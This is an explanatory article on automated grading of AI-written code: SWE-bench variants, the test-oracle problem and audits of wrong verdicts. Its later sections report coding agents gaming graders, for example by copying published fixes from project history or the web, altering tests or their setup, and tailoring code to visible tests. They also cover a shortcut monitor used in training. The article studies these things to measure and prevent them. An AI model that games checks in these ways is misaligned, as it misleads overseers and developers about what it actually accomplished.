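# Reliability of automated graders for AI-written software

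## How is AI-written software graded automatically?

An automated grader is a program or a language model that decides whether a piece of software succeeds at its task. AI companies depend on graders because coding agents (language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until they finish a software task) produce far more code than people have time to review. When a company releases a model, it publishes the percentage of tasks in a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks, that the grader marked as successful. The same kind of verdict serves as the reward during training, so the model learns to do more of whatever passed. Grading errors can therefore distort both the published score and what the model learns.

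Most graders for code run tests. A test is a short program that calls some part of the software with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Programmers have long written tests for their own projects, and the best-known benchmarks for coding agents reuse those tests.

### One task, from issue to verdict

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, contains a function named `kernS` that turns text into an algebraic expression. The function used to crash on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. A user reported the crash in an issue, a public bug report, on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. A contributor then submitted a pull request, a proposed code change, with a fix and a new test. The maintainers merged it.

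Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, found a way to turn thousands of such episodes into tasks. Their script splits the pull request in two. Edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path become the test patch, and all other edits become the reference solution, which many papers call the gold patch. The agent gets the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository (the project's whole folder of code) from just before the repair. It gets neither the reference solution nor the tests, hence the name hidden tests. It looks around the code, edits it and submits a patch, meaning its set of code changes. Grading then runs as follows:

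1. The grader resets a clean copy of the repository to the snapshot and installs it with the versions of Python and other packages that suit that release.
2. It adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit onto the code, the grader tries to mend its formatting and applies it again. A second failure means a score of zero.
3. It runs the tests and converts the log into a pass or a fail for each one.
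4. It checks those results against two lists, which the benchmark's builders drew up beforehand by running the same tests without and with the reference solution.

One list holds the fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and must pass on the new. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows the deciding line for the SymPy task, which asserts that `kernS` returns `2*x/(x-1)` for the input in the issue. The other list holds the pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, which passed before the change and must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The agent resolves the task only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks one old feature scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing.

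In the median task, the issue is 140 words long, the reference solution changes about 15 lines, and 51 regression tests cover the old behaviour. Only 40% of tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test to check the new behaviour, so in the other 60% a single test determines whether the agent's fix is accepted. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the regression tests come only from the files that the test patch touches. An agent's patch can therefore break a distant part of the project and still pass.

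### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues used an almost fully automatic process to select them from about 90,000 pull requests, keeping merged ones that resolved an issue, changed test files and made at least one failing test pass. OpenAI later had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the longer ones as it could. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses larger tasks, with reference solutions that change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Of its 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 are public, 858 are kept private to check for overfitting later, and 276 come from code bought from startups.

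SWE-bench Verified was the usual benchmark until February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tests and contamination (models had seen some of the tasks or solutions during training). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Frontier models' pass rates on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

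### Other kinds of grader

Some graders compare the final state the agent leaves behind with the expected one, and ignore the code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent whose grader checks the database for a reservation instead of relying on the agent's statement that the flight is booked. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a whole computer, scripts inspect files, application settings and database contents after the agent stops. This method works when someone can specify the correct final state in advance.

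An open-ended task, such as building a website for a bakery, has many acceptable results. A language model can grade such a task as a "model judge", usually with a rubric, a written list of criteria that it applies one by one. A plain model judge reads the code or looks at screenshots, while an agentic judge also runs the software, clicks through it and inspects what happens. Developers still calibrate model judges against human reviewers, but human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Anthropic defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and many open-ended requests would not meet that condition.

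Developers can combine these methods. Anthropic describes an example grader for a login bug fix that uses tests, a rubric for code quality, automatic code analysis and a check of the security log. It adds that in practice most coding evaluations use only tests for correctness and a rubric for quality.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Suppose an online shop wants 10% off every order above $100, but an agent writes code that subtracts a flat $15 instead. The hidden test checks a $150 order, for which the code returns the correct total of $135, so the code passes. A $200 order would come to $185 instead of $180. Passing a wrong submission like this is called a false acceptance.

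Another agent gets the discount right and rejects orders with a negative total, using the message "Total cannot be negative". The hidden test checks for "Invalid total", which isn't in the request, so the grader fails a correct submission. This error is called a false rejection.

Many papers call these errors false positives and false negatives. A false acceptance can be an accident, as with the flat discount, or the agent can cause it, for instance by finding the published repair online or altering the tests. The second kind is called gaming the grader, or reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds the Qwen models, classes it as a special case of false acceptance.

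### Why no grader is perfect

Software testers met this problem long before language models. They call any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the test oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, pin it down with two definitions. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and let *D* be the oracle that the tester actually has. For any observed behaviour *a*:

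- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*: whatever it accepts is right.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*: whatever is right, it accepts.

A sound oracle makes no false acceptances, and a complete one makes no false rejections. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a grader that fails everything is sound and a grader that passes everything is complete. Barr and colleagues hold that oracles cannot in general be both, and that nobody can know the ground-truth oracle *G* except in the most trivial cases.

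*G* is out of reach largely because people write down only part of what they want. The shop never said whether shipping counts towards the $100, and its owner may not have an opinion until a customer complains. Hidden tests taken from a pull request are further limited because, as OpenAI observes, programmers write them to validate one specific change rather than to set a standard that any valid solution could meet.

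Even if the shop had specified everything it wanted, tests would check only a sample of the code's behaviour. The discount function accepts any order total, and the test used only one. Builders of graders do run a basic check. The Qwen Team, for example, requires each grader to fail the buggy repository and pass the repaired one. This confirms the grader's verdict on those two versions, but it doesn't show how the grader handles a near-miss, which is a submission that someone has deliberately made wrong in one respect to see whether the grader catches it.

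Automated grading also has a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, rules out any general procedure for deciding a non-trivial property of what programs do, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no grader can correctly tell, for every program, whether it computes squares. Given any program *a* and any input *i*, one can write a new program *t* that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns the square of its own input. This new program computes squares if *a* finishes on *i*, and never returns anything if *a* runs forever. An infallible grader could therefore be used to determine whether *a* finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do that for all programs.

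The theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program. A grader can still be right about many programs, or err in only one direction, and proofs about one particular program are still possible. The theorem also applies only to an exactly stated property, and the shop never stated one. The faults that OpenAI's reviewers list in SWE-Bench Pro are tests that enforce unstated details, prompts that omit requirements or mislead, and tests that check too little. Unwritten intent and testing too few inputs are enough to explain these faults without the theorem.

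*The Verification Horizon* turns the practical side of the problem into three demands on a grader. Scalability means that it is cheap enough to run at the volume that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the verdict reflects. Robustness is whether the verdict stays faithful on odd or hostile submissions, including those of a model that training keeps pushing towards the grader's weak spots. Most existing graders, the paper claims, meet two of the three:

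- Tests are scalable and relatively robust, but they cover only a thin layer of intent.
- Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them.
- Human experts are faithful and robust, but their work does not scale.

This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and "relatively robust" seems to overstate how reliable tests are. In the Qwen Team's own experiments, an average of 28.57% of one model's attempts across three benchmarks passed the tests but also triggered a monitor for shortcuts.

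### Harder tasks, stricter tests, more trustworthy verdicts

Models can score badly on a benchmark because its tasks are hard, its tests are strict or its verdicts are untrustworthy, so a low score alone does not show that the benchmark is rigorous. A task is harder if a capable programmer needs more skill or time to do it. A test is stricter if fewer patches pass it. A verdict is more trustworthy if pass and fail more closely match correct and incorrect code. Difficulty, strictness and trustworthiness can each change without the others.

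One SWE-bench task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's contributors agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. The difficulty has little to do with programming, so although the test is very strict, its result is very weak evidence of how well an agent programs.

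Adding a $200 order to the shop's hidden test would also make that test stricter, but it would improve the verdict, because the new check rejects the flat $15 discount without rejecting any correct patch. Whether extra strictness helps depends on which patches it rejects. Brand and Denain warn that adding tests only the reference solution can pass makes a task harder, if not impossible.

A change that makes grades more trustworthy can also make the task easier. SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent the name of any new function that the hidden tests call. This prevents a common false rejection, in which correct code fails because it uses a different name, but it also removes some guesswork. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real software work is often underspecified and that a version of the benchmark without the added requirements might be interesting too.

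OpenAI faced the same ambiguity when its GPT-4o model scored 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of quick tasks, so the higher score might have meant only that the benchmark was easier. To find out, OpenAI compared scores within bands of estimated difficulty. If only the share of easy tasks had changed, the score within each band would have stayed the same, as it roughly did on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier and easier subset. On Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. At least part of the gain therefore came from removing tasks that no agent could fairly have passed.

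A task that every agent fails is just as ambiguous. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts, the task is most likely broken. Similarly, in the Qwen Team's data, low-quality tasks were much more common among those its model never solved than among those it solved often.

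## How often do test-based graders give the wrong verdict?

Auditors haven't agreed on a single error rate for any coding benchmark's grader, partly because they count different things. Some count faulty tasks, whose tests would reject at least one reasonable fix or accept a wrong one. Others count wrong verdicts, which are individual patches that got the wrong grade. A faulty task can still produce many correct verdicts, because an agent passes if it happens to write the fix the tests expect. Most audits count faulty tasks, and several began with tasks that agents kept failing, because false rejections are concentrated there.

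### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the task never mentions. The other 7 had assorted problems.

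The 82 tasks are 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, so the audit doesn't show that most of the benchmark is broken. The share of broken tasks could be higher than 16%, since OpenAI did not review 362 of the 500.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. The task concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and asked to see `a : String`. The contributor who fixed this wrote a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. An agent that handles the hints correctly but gives its function another name scores zero, because Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

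The hidden tests for sympy-18199 are too wide, meaning they check behavior that the task doesn't describe. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, it misses the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The pull request behind the task fixed three issues, and according to its notes the function now also supports values of *p* that aren't prime. The agent sees only one of the issues, but the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

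GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible because of tests like these. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. That suggested contamination, so OpenAI tested for it across the whole benchmark. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the reference solution and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to elicit what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized. One judge model rated how much task-specific detail each answer contained, and another checked the strong cases for whether GPT-5 had revealed too much.

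All three models reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from inside the astronomy library Astropy word for word. OpenAI published examples without a count, so the probe doesn't show how much of a score comes from memory. But contamination can hide a faulty test from anyone who relies on pass rates, because a model that remembered the name `get_annotation` would pass and make the test look fair.

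### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and colleagues tried to keep such faults out of SWE-Bench Pro. They ran the tests on each reference solution several times to catch unreliable ones, and had people remove tests that were irrelevant or too broad. OpenAI nevertheless found faults throughout the benchmark in July 2026. It used an automated filter on the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, investigator agents examined each repository, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI sorts the faults into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts,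 and low-coverage tests that let an incomplete fix pass.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so both totals may be too low.

The benchmark's maintainers then reviewed all 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% of the benchmark in total. That figure is much higher than OpenAI's 30%, but it counts every task they edited or discarded, including 223 where the only specific change was to the grading files, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when one package would have been enough. The tests required something the instructions didn't state in 141 tasks and contradicted the instructions in another 15, or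 21% of the benchmark in total. The tests checked too little in 34 tasks, or about 5%.

The maintainers hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours checking the 200 tasks that two model-assisted audits had flagged. They decided that 45 of these tasks had been wrongly flagged. They rewrote unclear instructions but left the tests alone, and a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task then had to solve the repaired one. One repaired task asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name can't be read, the hidden test expects `Sample`, but agents that followed the original instructions returned `Sample.app`. No agent had solved this task, but once the instructions said to remove `.app`, all five systems the team tried solved it. This is good evidence that the agents had already been capable of the work.

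### Why the estimates differ

The OpenAI audits started from tasks that already looked suspicious, whereas *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined every task in both benchmarks. It gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the instructions and tests for each task and asked each model whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. It counted a task as overspecified only if both models answered no, which they did for 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%).

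Aggarwal and Hu checked the pair on 206 tasks with known answers. It caught 100 of 112 overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 fair ones. These two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out, so correcting for them leaves the Verified figure at about 23%. But the 206 tasks were clear cases, and all the fair ones came from Verified, so the figure for Pro is less certain.

Their results also show that the share of tasks flagged depends heavily on which tasks an auditor picks. The models flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. The same models using the same criterion could therefore have reported 85%, 23% or 5%. As agents improve, they solve more of the fair tasks, so faulty tasks make up a growing share of those still unsolved.

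Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found the same pattern in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. They required stronger proof of each fault. When a model suspected that a test was unfair, a coding agent had to write an alternative fix that followed the issue, and the fault counted only if the tests rejected that fix. Models still decided whether the alternative was reasonable. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a fault. In the training sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had unfair tests that the researchers could not repair by clarifying the issue, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. The 55% rate is probably higher than on Verified because SWE-Gym's builders checked the tests only against the original code and the reference solution.

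The choice of tasks explains part of the gap between OpenAI's result and an earlier, more favourable estimate by Brand and Denain. In 2025 they found 85 Verified tasks that the five best submissions had all failed, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%. They settled on 5% to 10%. OpenAI's reviewers also worked on often-failed tasks, but rejected 59% of them. They looked at more tasks than Brand and Denain, with at least six people on each, and may have had a stricter idea of fairness. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's review, still gives the 5% to 10% estimate on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

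METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found an even lower rate. As a side check in a study of passing patches, it asked maintainers to review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27 tasks, or 3.7%. With so few tasks, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. METR also checked whether particular failed patches were valid, not whether the tests were fair. A task can have an unfair test even when the patch that failed it is wrong, and maintainers can reject working code because they dislike how it is written.

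| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | What the reviewers examined | Result | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 tasks that five top submissions all failed | 14 invalid | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 flawed | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 tasks, judged by two models | 117 flagged | 23% |
| METR | 31 failed patches on 27 tasks | Valid patch rejected on 1 task | no estimate |

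Aggarwal and Hu also estimated how many wrong verdicts the faulty tasks caused. They took the 30 best submissions and collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the new-behaviour tests of flagged tasks. A model then loosened the test requirements that the instructions had left open, and 1,331 of the patches passed. If all of these were correct, about 9% of the roughly 15,000 verdicts on those submissions would be false rejections. The real figure is probably lower, because loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original test was fair. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed them passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete fixes.

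### Wrong patches that pass

False acceptances can only be found by rechecking patches that passed. The best-known early attempt is by Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They took 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three agents of the time, and first ran each project's whole test suite on them instead of just the files that the benchmark uses. This exposed 68 patches, or 7.8%, that had broken something elsewhere.

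A patch can be wrong in ways that no existing test covers, so the researchers also built a tool called PatchDiff. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference solution, and asks for a test that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't say which behaviour the user wanted.

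One of the wrong patches concerns SymPy's `Point2D`, which represents a point on a plane. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. When evaluation is off, the agent's patch skips the check that rejects imaginary coordinates. The crash disappears and the hidden tests pass, but SymPy now accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

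Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong, based on the 22 certain cases and the failures in the full test suites. This would have inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (their abstract gives 6.2). If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be around 30%, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as correct when the issue is vague.

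The agents in that study are now old, but the problem persists. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different patches with which a small 2026 model had passed SWE-Gym tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if two larger models both called it incorrect and a script could show that it had broken existing behaviour. They found that 26.1% were wrong, and the models didn't agree that another 37.3% were correct. Two of the researchers then checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without seeing the verdicts. One agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12. At that rate, the share of wrong patches would fall to about a fifth. Similarly, stricter tests written by other researchers reject about 20% of the passing patches from the best submissions on SWE-bench Verified.

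False rejections cluster in tasks that agents rarely solve, but false acceptances were common at every level of difficulty that Zhang and colleagues measured, with 19% to 36% of passing patches wrong. An auditor looking for false acceptances therefore has to check passes on easy tasks as well.

### Both errors in one sample

In a study reported by VentureBeat in May 2026, the startup Datacurve looked for both kinds of error. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and ran ten model configurations three times on each, for about 900 trials. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. In 8.5% of cases, the hidden tests had accepted a patch that this model considered wrong, and in 24% they had rejected one that it considered correct.

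The tests appear to have accepted a wrong patch in 8.5% of all trials and rejected a correct one in 24%. Those figures add up to 32.5%, which is close to the overall disagreement rate of about 32% that VentureBeat reports. VentureBeat's wording suggests instead that the tests accept 8.5% of all wrong patches and reject 24% of all correct ones, but then the overall rate would be a weighted average of the two figures and couldn't exceed 24%.

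Most readers would want to know what share of passes and what share of failures are wrong, and these rates are higher than the rates across all trials. For example, if half of the trials passed, then out of every 100 trials, 8.5 of the 50 passes would be wrong (17%), and 24 of the 50 failures would be correct patches (48%).

These numbers need some caution, partly because Datacurve has commercial interests and published the audit with a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which the same procedure gives error shares of 0.3% and 1.1%. The second opinions came from a model, which can also misjudge a patch, and no human reviewed them. The sample is also small, because the 900 trials cover only 30 tasks. If about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, a random draw of 30 could easily contain six broken tasks or twelve, and each one affects up to 30 trials. Still, the result fits the other audits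 of SWE-Bench Pro, which also found many more tests that demand too much than tests that check too little.

### When the reference solution fails

A grader can also fail a correct patch because of a problem with the test environment, such as a required library that is no longer available or a test that runs out of memory. OpenAI warned in 2024 that valid solutions to SWE-bench tasks could fail for such reasons. The simplest way to check for these problems is to submit the reference solutions, which should score 100%.

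The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) describes a team that ran the 500 reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified through the benchmark's tests. At first only 454 passed. After the team downloaded the official software images again, 481 did. Some of the remaining failures came from the team's company network, so it moved to a clean environment and ran everything ten times. In that environment, 491 tasks passed every time, 2 passed nine times out of ten and 7 never passed, for an average of 492.8 per run. Evaluators often drop tasks that don't run reliably on their own systems. Epoch AI leaves out 16, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477.

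The team's results were far worse on FeatBench, a set of 156 tasks that ask for new features. The reference solutions passed only 37% of the time, and the tasks from one project, about a third of the benchmark, failed in every run. A first round of repairs to the environment raised GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.0%. After more repairs and the removal of one task, the reference solutions passed 99.8% of the time.

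The noise is much smaller on a well-maintained benchmark. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded the same patches behind 1,929 recorded verdicts on SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 23 cases, or 1.2%, the recorded verdict differed from all six reruns, and 7 of these disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the software images changed 16 verdicts, or 0.83%. SWE-Bench Pro was less stable in their tests. Of 112 patches that the official grader had failed, 9 passed in every rerun, and the researchers did not establish why.

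Running the reference solution doesn't catch every environment fault, because an environment can work for that solution but not for others. Ding and colleagues showed this with a few Go programming tasks, chosen because their reference solutions change which outside libraries the project uses. They cut off the network and supplied only the library versions each reference solution needs. All the reference solutions passed, but 6 of 15 patches that had passed before now failed. All 6 passed again once the grader had the versions they used.

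Dan and colleagues found a similar problem in SWE-Bench Pro itself. One task is to change a setting in a program called Flipt, and every correct patch also updates an example configuration file. The hidden tests include their own edit to that file. When the old grader tried to add the tests, the two edits conflicted, and the agent failed even though its code was correct. Such conflicts invalidated 44 runs by two models, and they stopped once the grader restored the original file before adding the tests.

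## What happens when an agent games its grader?

The agent that stopped SymPy from checking for imaginary coordinates made an ordinary mistake that the hidden tests happened not to cover. Such mistakes should become rarer as agents get better at programming. But an agent that games its grader finds the gap itself, using much the same skills that good engineering requires, such as exploring an unfamiliar system and trying another idea when the first fails. False acceptances from gaming can therefore become more common as agents improve.

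Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports evidence of agents gaming their graders from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro in the usual environment and again in one that hid each project's history and blocked most of the internet. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Capability doesn't fully explain these differences, since on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points and GPT-5.5 lost only 3.4.

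Training can also directly teach a model to game its grader, since a gamed pass earns the same reward as an honest one. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a case at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, a model in training rose 20% on SWE-Bench Pro to about 64%, which would have put it above much bigger models at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The cause was project history left inside the tasks. Graders that read code instead of running tests can also be gamed. Models that the Qwen Team trained against a judge that reads source code learned to write longer code.

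### Routes to an unearned pass

An agent can game its grader most directly by using an existing solution. Tasks built from real bugs have a published fix, which may be on the web, in later versions of the project or in the model's memory. The agent may also be able to change files the grader relies on, such as the tests or the settings that control them. If the agent can see some of the tests, it can write code that handles those examples and little else.

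METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models changing tests and scoring code, and finding existing answers, even though METR had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench without solving any task.

*The Verification Horizon* reports that one model tailored its code to visible tests in 30.00% of attempts during training, altered the test setup in 8.25%, and altered the tests or their expected results in 3.69%. It fetched a finished solution in 4.32%, and 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. Attempts in which the model altered the tests or the setup passed less often than average, which the Qwen Team attributes to its earlier work on closing known leaks. Another possible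 reason is that agents tamper mainly on tasks they are already failing.

These categories are broad. One of the team's examples of tampering is an agent that added a new test file to reproduce a bug, which programmers do routinely.

### Cheating, or using what was there?

Datacurve, whose audit disputed about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro verdicts it checked, also tagged over 12% of the Claude Opus runs it reviewed as copying the solution from the repository's history. It tagged none of the GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 runs this way.

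A copied fix is no evidence that an agent can repair code, whether or not the copying counts as cheating. It can be seen as cheating because the task was to fix a bug, and a developer who hands in someone else's fix hasn't shown any ability to write one. It can also be seen as Claude making ordinary use of an environment that permitted it. Programmers consult project history all the time, and at work it would be odd to rewrite a repair that a colleague had already merged. Jain accepts that some evaluations should give agents this kind of access, as long as everyone knows what the score then means.

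The two readings predict different behaviour once someone forbids copying. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested this with three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, after removing later versions from each project's history. When the models received the usual instructions, which neither allow nor forbid looking for the solution, a panel of three model judges found an attempted shortcut in 61% to 90% of runs. The researchers then added an instruction to work only from the repository provided, without upstream code, later versions or memorized solutions. Attempts fell to 10% to 14% of runs, even with the internet available.

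Most of the copying therefore looks like models doing something they were still allowed to do. The remaining attempts are harder to excuse but also hard to count. When people checked the judges' verdicts on one of the models under the stricter instruction, they disagreed with 11% to 23% of them, which is about as large as the rate of attempts itself. Wording can also increase the number of attempts, as Jain saw when Cursor told models to keep working without stopping.

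| SWE-bench Multilingual, share of all runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, usual instructions | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Passed with help from a shortcut | 35.7% | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| Passed, network cut | 71.2% | 75.1% | 76.9% |
| Passed, told to work independently | 73.4% | 75.3% | 76.9% |

The share of passes that used a shortcut is a poor guide to how much shortcuts inflate the score. A shortcut helped with most of the passes for two of these models, but forbidding shortcuts lowered no model's score by more than 13 points. Jain's figures show the same pattern. A model that reviewed 731 runs by Opus 4.8, without information on which had passed, judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Those runs represent about 55 of every 100 tasks, yet closing the routes lowered the score by only 14 points. The agents mostly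 looked up answers that they could also have worked out or recalled from memory, and a sealed environment doesn't prevent recall.

Most of the retrieval Jain found was through the web (57% of runs) rather than the project's history (9%). Sometimes the environment prompted the search. In one task, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq, but the installed copy already contained the fix, so the agent inferred that a fix existed and searched for it.

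### Attempts that earn nothing

Blocking access to the answer doesn't stop agents from looking for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents had read-only access to files, no network, and a project history with no later versions. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer. Typically, an agent began with honest work, and when that stalled, it searched the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, and finally the rest of the machine. Only two tasks had no such attempts, and both were among the easiest by Gui's measure.

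Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, triggered only one warning pattern, on one task where inspecting the installed software was a reasonable part of the job. The same model retrieved many fixes in Cursor's tests, where it had open web access. The setups differ in other ways too, but the contrast is consistent with a model that uses a published fix when one is easy to find and doesn't go looking for one otherwise.

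Gui argues that models learned to hunt for answers by training in environments that leaked them. Poolside's experience over a weekend shows that this can happen. But Gui compared finished models without varying their training, so this explanation is still a guess. The study also leaves out OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen models.

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted attempts to game the grader on much longer jobs, such as building a working copy of the chat service Slack, with time limits of two to ten hours. Before accepting a task, they had an adversarial agent look for ways to pass it without doing the work, and they blocked known shortcuts while the tested agents ran. They ran 13 combinations of agent and model five times on each of 20 tasks, and a model judge rated all 1,300 runs for suspicious behaviour. Agents attempted a shortcut in 13.8% of runs. In 132 runs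 (10.2%), they submitted work that contained a shortcut, and none of those runs earned any reward.

Desai and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because they can detect a shortcut only if it leaves a trace in the record of the run or sets off an alarm in the grader. The same limit applies to the zero, because a shortcut that neither the grader nor the judge caught would count as an honest success.

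GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Datacurve found the opposite order, so a model's rate of gaming in one environment is evidently a poor guide to its rate in another.

### Training with a monitor

The Qwen Team tested whether training could stop a model from gaming its grader. It trained Qwen-Turbo on software tasks, rewarding it when the tests passed. The team used a monitor in one version of this training and left it out of the other for comparison. The monitor logged each attempt's commands, network use, opened and edited files, and final patch. It then checked the log against a list of risky patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening its changes, and any match reduced the reward. After each stage, a reviewing agent read a sample of new attempts, favouring those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The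 team added any recurring new shortcut to the list.

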